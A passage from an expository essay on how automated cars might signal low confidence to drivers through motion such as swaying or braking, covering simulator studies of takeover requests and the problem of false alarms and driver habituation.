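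The car's own movement could do the same job. *Method to Gain Driver's Attention for Autonomous Vehicle* (Caveney, 2016), a Toyota patent application, proposes getting the driver's attention through the path the car plans. It describes a design and gives no evidence that drivers would respond. Researchers in Germany have studied cars that deliberately pitch and roll to show people what the automation is doing. People found these cars more predictable, but the movements distracted them when they were busy with something else. Finding the car more predictable may help drivers, but it doesn't show that they would take over sooner or drive better afterwards.

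Ordinary driving also moves people, which affects how they respond to warnings. In *Feel the movement*, Sadeghian Borojeni, Boll and colleagues (2018) tested takeover requests in a simulator that physically moved. Earlier research, often in simulators that stayed still, had found that people respond quickly to urgent signals. In the moving simulator, how quickly they responded depended on the road context of the request. A car that swayed to express doubt might therefore be easy to understand on a straight road but hard to distinguish from normal cornering on a bend.

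These studies do not establish how quickly or how well people take over when a car expresses low confidence by braking, swaying or moving the seat. An experiment to test this would have to give the same warning at the same moment through movement and through a display, then compare how quickly drivers take over and how well they drive afterward. Both measures are needed because a driver who takes the wheel sooner may still swerve into the next lane.

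### After the hundredth warning

False alarms are a bigger problem for cars because failures are rarer. Suppose a car meets 1,000 difficult situations and the driver needs to take over in ten of them. If the car warns the driver before 80% of those ten and 10% of the other 990, it gives 8 justified warnings and 99 false ones, so only about one warning in 13 is justified. At the same rates, two in three warnings were justified for the robot in the earlier example, which failed in 20 of 100 attempts.

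After a dozen false alarms, a driver may reasonably start to ignore them. A short experiment is unlikely to show the full extent of this *habituation*, the weakening of a response after repeated exposure to a signal. The simulator study of reduced-confidence notifications, for example, had 16 moments in a 32-minute drive when the car might lose its lane. Drivers have good reason to stay alert when such moments come every two minutes, but on a real commute they might go months without one.

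Repeated exposure can also increase trust in a system. When 50 people watched videos of an automated car's uncertain detections and predictions twice a day for three days, their trust and sense of safety rose. They may have learned what the car could do or just got used to it. It isn't possible to tell which from their ratings, because watching videos didn't test whether they would take over at the right moment.

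People may habituate to movement differently than to a display, because they can learn not to look at a screen but can't easily avoid feeling a car sway. They might keep noticing the signal for longer, or become annoyed enough to switch the automation off. In the example above, a car that swayed at every warning would disturb its passengers unnecessarily 99 times. A quiet display could show everyday changes in uncertainty with less disturbance, leaving movement for the few situations in which the driver is likely to be needed.
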